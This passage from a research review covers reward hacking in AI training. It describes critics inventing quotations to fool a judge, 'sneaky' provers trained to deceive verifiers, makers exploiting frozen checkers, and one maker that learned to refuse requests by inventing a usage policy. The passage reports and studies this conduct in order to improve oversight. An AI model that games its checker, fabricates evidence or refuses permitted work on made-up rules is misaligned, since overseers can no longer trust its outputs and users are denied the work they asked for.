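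A critic that can recognize correct solutions may still fail to convince the judge. The researchers trained a critic to classify solutions using the correct answers, and it learned to do so reasonably well, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the right verdict. They also tried a weaker judge that couldn't reason before answering and had to reply in fewer than 50 words. Some critics then invented quotations from the solution, and the judge often accepted them. Letting the maker reply to the critique brought accuracy almost back to the level reached with the normal judge and a critic.

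### Why other experiments found less

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues contrast their results with a similar 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which the maker's accuracy also rose but the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections. Carro and colleagues still describe preventing this kind of exploitation as an open challenge.

The maker's accuracy can improve even while the critic is misleading the judge, because training compares several solutions to the same problem. Suppose the critic is so persuasive that the judge accepts only 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. Correct solutions still get four times as much reward on average, so the maker learns to produce them. But the same judge would be nearly useless for reviewing finished work, because it would reject 80% of correct solutions.

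The difficulty of the problems may explain part of the difference between the two experiments. Wells and colleagues' model could already solve most of its problems, so they restricted its reasoning to leave room for improvement. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues used harder problems and more capable models. Their limit on critiques probably mattered too, because their critic also dominated the game until they imposed it.

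Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment tested whether the critic needs to improve at all. They imitated training by selecting from large pools of text, without changing any model's weights. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, and in some tests 20 replies to each critique. They then favoured the solutions the judge rated highest, and separately varied how strongly they favoured the most damaging critiques. Adding an ordinary critic often improved the chosen solutions, but favouring the most damaging critiques made almost no further difference.

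In preliminary experiments, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues found instead that critics that stayed frozen while the maker trained did no better than having no critic, and sometimes did worse. Training can turn a rare trick into a habit that works on every problem, whereas selection can only pick from what a model already writes. In another of their experiments, the ability to convince the judge carried over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill did. A frozen critic that misses a trick once may miss it every time, while a critic that trains alongside the maker can learn to expose it.

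Gould and colleagues also used only 28 problems in their main tests, partly because each cost about $500 in model calls. Their debaters couldn't reason privately, and the judge gave its verdict in a single token. The researchers suggest that critics may need to improve only once the maker has learned to exploit an ordinary critic.

### Makers that are easier to check

Another approach is to train the maker to write solutions that a weak checker can follow. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried this at OpenAI with school maths problems. They first rewarded a model only for correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions became so strange that people with 45 seconds to check each one made more mistakes.

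The researchers then set up a game between a large maker (the prover) and a much smaller checker (the verifier). In each round, they first trained the verifier to tell right solutions from wrong ones, then trained the maker in two roles. The maker earned rewards for convincing the verifier with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and with wrong ones in its "sneaky" role. In the next round, the researchers trained the verifier again on examples that included the latest sneaky solutions.

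Over several rounds, the sneaky maker needed more and more training to fool the verifier. The helpful maker became much more accurate, and people found its solutions easier to judge. By the end, they were as easy to check as those it had written before training. But it was still less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers, a gap known as the "legibility tax". *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports accuracies of about 60% for the helpful maker and 80% for the model trained only for correct answers.

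The game worked when the verifier's initial training had used between a thousandth and about a sixtieth as much computation as the maker's. Smaller verifiers were too weak. A verifier as large as the maker did not become harder to fool, and the maker's solutions were difficult to follow. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a maker can more easily anticipate the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself, which would be a reason to use a different model as the checker during training. However, they had not tuned the settings for every verifier size.

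Kim and Lee tried to avoid the loss of accuracy that comes from training a model to make its work checkable. They trained a solver only to get the right answer, and a separate translator to rewrite the solution so the verifier could check it, while keeping the solver's answer. The solver got 57.0% of school maths problems right and the translated solutions 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for a single model trained the usual way to do both jobs. That model had to write its solution without reasoning first, which may explain part of its low score. Kim and Lee used small, old models and didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check.

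*RL Tango* (2025) also trains a maker and a verifier in alternation, but its goal is to make the maker more accurate. The verifier comments on each step of a solution, and the maker is rewarded for steps the verifier approves and for a correct final answer. Across five sets of competition problems, this raised accuracy by an average of 25.5% compared with rewarding only correct final answers. Early in training, when most solutions were wrong, the verifier tended to reject everything, so the researchers gave more weight to its verdicts on the few correct ones.

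### Freezing or retraining the checker

A frozen checker gives the maker a fixed target, so any weakness the maker finds will keep earning rewards. A better checker has fewer weaknesses. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues write that reward hacking gets worse when the checker is weaker than the maker, but in Wang's experiments the checker's own accuracy seemed to matter more than its lead over the maker. One checker was fooled three and a half times sooner than a more accurate checker, despite having a larger lead over its maker. Wang's 12 pairings of maker and checker are too few to settle the question, and almost all the checkers were at least as large as the makers.

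Retraining the checker on the maker's latest work can close the gaps the maker has found. In one version of their game, Kirchner and colleagues rewarded the maker only for the checker's score, whether or not its answers were right. In early rounds, the maker's accuracy eventually collapsed, but the collapse generally came later after each retraining of the checker. A pilot study found no sign that people became better at judging the solutions.

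Retraining the checker is difficult because someone has to label which of the new solutions are wrong. Kirchner and colleagues and *RL Tango* used only problems with known answers, while DeepSeek relied on mathematicians' scores before it automated the labels for its verifier. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that retraining alone may lead the maker and checker to converge on a new form of reward hacking that is harder to detect.

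In *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026), correcting a weak checker helped, but far less than replacing it with a sound one. For 250 steps, an automated search altered computer programs and kept whichever version the checker scored highest. With the weak checker frozen, the programs' true score stalled at 0.178. When the researchers regularly corrected the checker using the programs' actual results, the true score reached 0.297 and was still rising. With a sound checker, it reached 0.869.

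Developers can also leave the main checker frozen and add to it. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), a separate model reads the maker's output during training and describes any new tricks it finds as behaviours to penalise. A judge then applies those penalties in later steps. The main checker doesn't need retraining, but any trick the separate model misses will go unpenalised.

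### Keeping one checker out of training

Once a checker supplies the reward, a rising score from it no longer shows that the work is improving. Developers can keep another checker out of training and use it only to measure progress. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues did this in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for medical and scientific questions that have no single right answer. One judge supplied the reward by scoring each response against a list of criteria. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 scored some of the same responses, but its scores were not used in training.

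With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the maker's reward rose sharply while the panel's scores levelled off. At regular intervals, the researchers checked the criteria that GPT-4o-mini had just begun to credit. The share that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Often, such a criterion had several parts and the response satisfied only some of them. With GPT-OSS-120B, a much better judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't tend to rise.

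Measuring progress with a held-out checker need not be expensive, because the checker doesn't have to score every response. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, used GPT-4o-mini to score every response during training and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much per token, only once every 20 steps. On a medical test, the scores from both judges rose at first. Claude's peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's kept climbing to 72%. A constant difference in strictness can't explain why one score fell while the other rose, although it could explain the size of the gap.

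Yang and colleagues also made the training judge harder to exploit by ignoring a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step, so that no single trick always worked. This raised Claude's scores late in training by up to 7 percentage points, though they still declined after peaking.

A held-out checker can share the training checker's weaknesses, especially if both use the same criteria. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained with the stronger judge, judges using the list of criteria preferred the trained model's responses to the original model's, while judges without the list preferred the original's. The trained model's responses covered more of the required points but were less accurate and less concise. Even a judge that applied the criteria perfectly would have missed this, because the criteria left out some of what made a response good.

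In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small judges to imitate the reasoning and scores of gpt-oss-120b, then used those judges to train a maker. The maker's scores from gpt-oss-120b, the held-out judge, rose too, which looked like real improvement. But the maker had learned to refuse requests, invent a usage policy that the request supposedly broke, and then declare its refusal appropriate. On a creative writing benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred the maker's output to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time.

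The small judges had learned from gpt-oss-120b, so gpt-oss-120b was never fully independent of the training. GPT-4.1 had no part in the training, but like gpt-oss-120b, it comes from OpenAI. A person reading a few of the responses would have noticed that the maker was refusing to do the work.

A checker can become less reliable even if its scores are never used as a reward. If a developer trains 20 versions of the maker and releases the one the checker scores highest, they are more likely to choose a version that exploits the checker's mistakes. If they keep changing the training until the checker gives higher scores, they are also training the maker to satisfy that checker, only more slowly.
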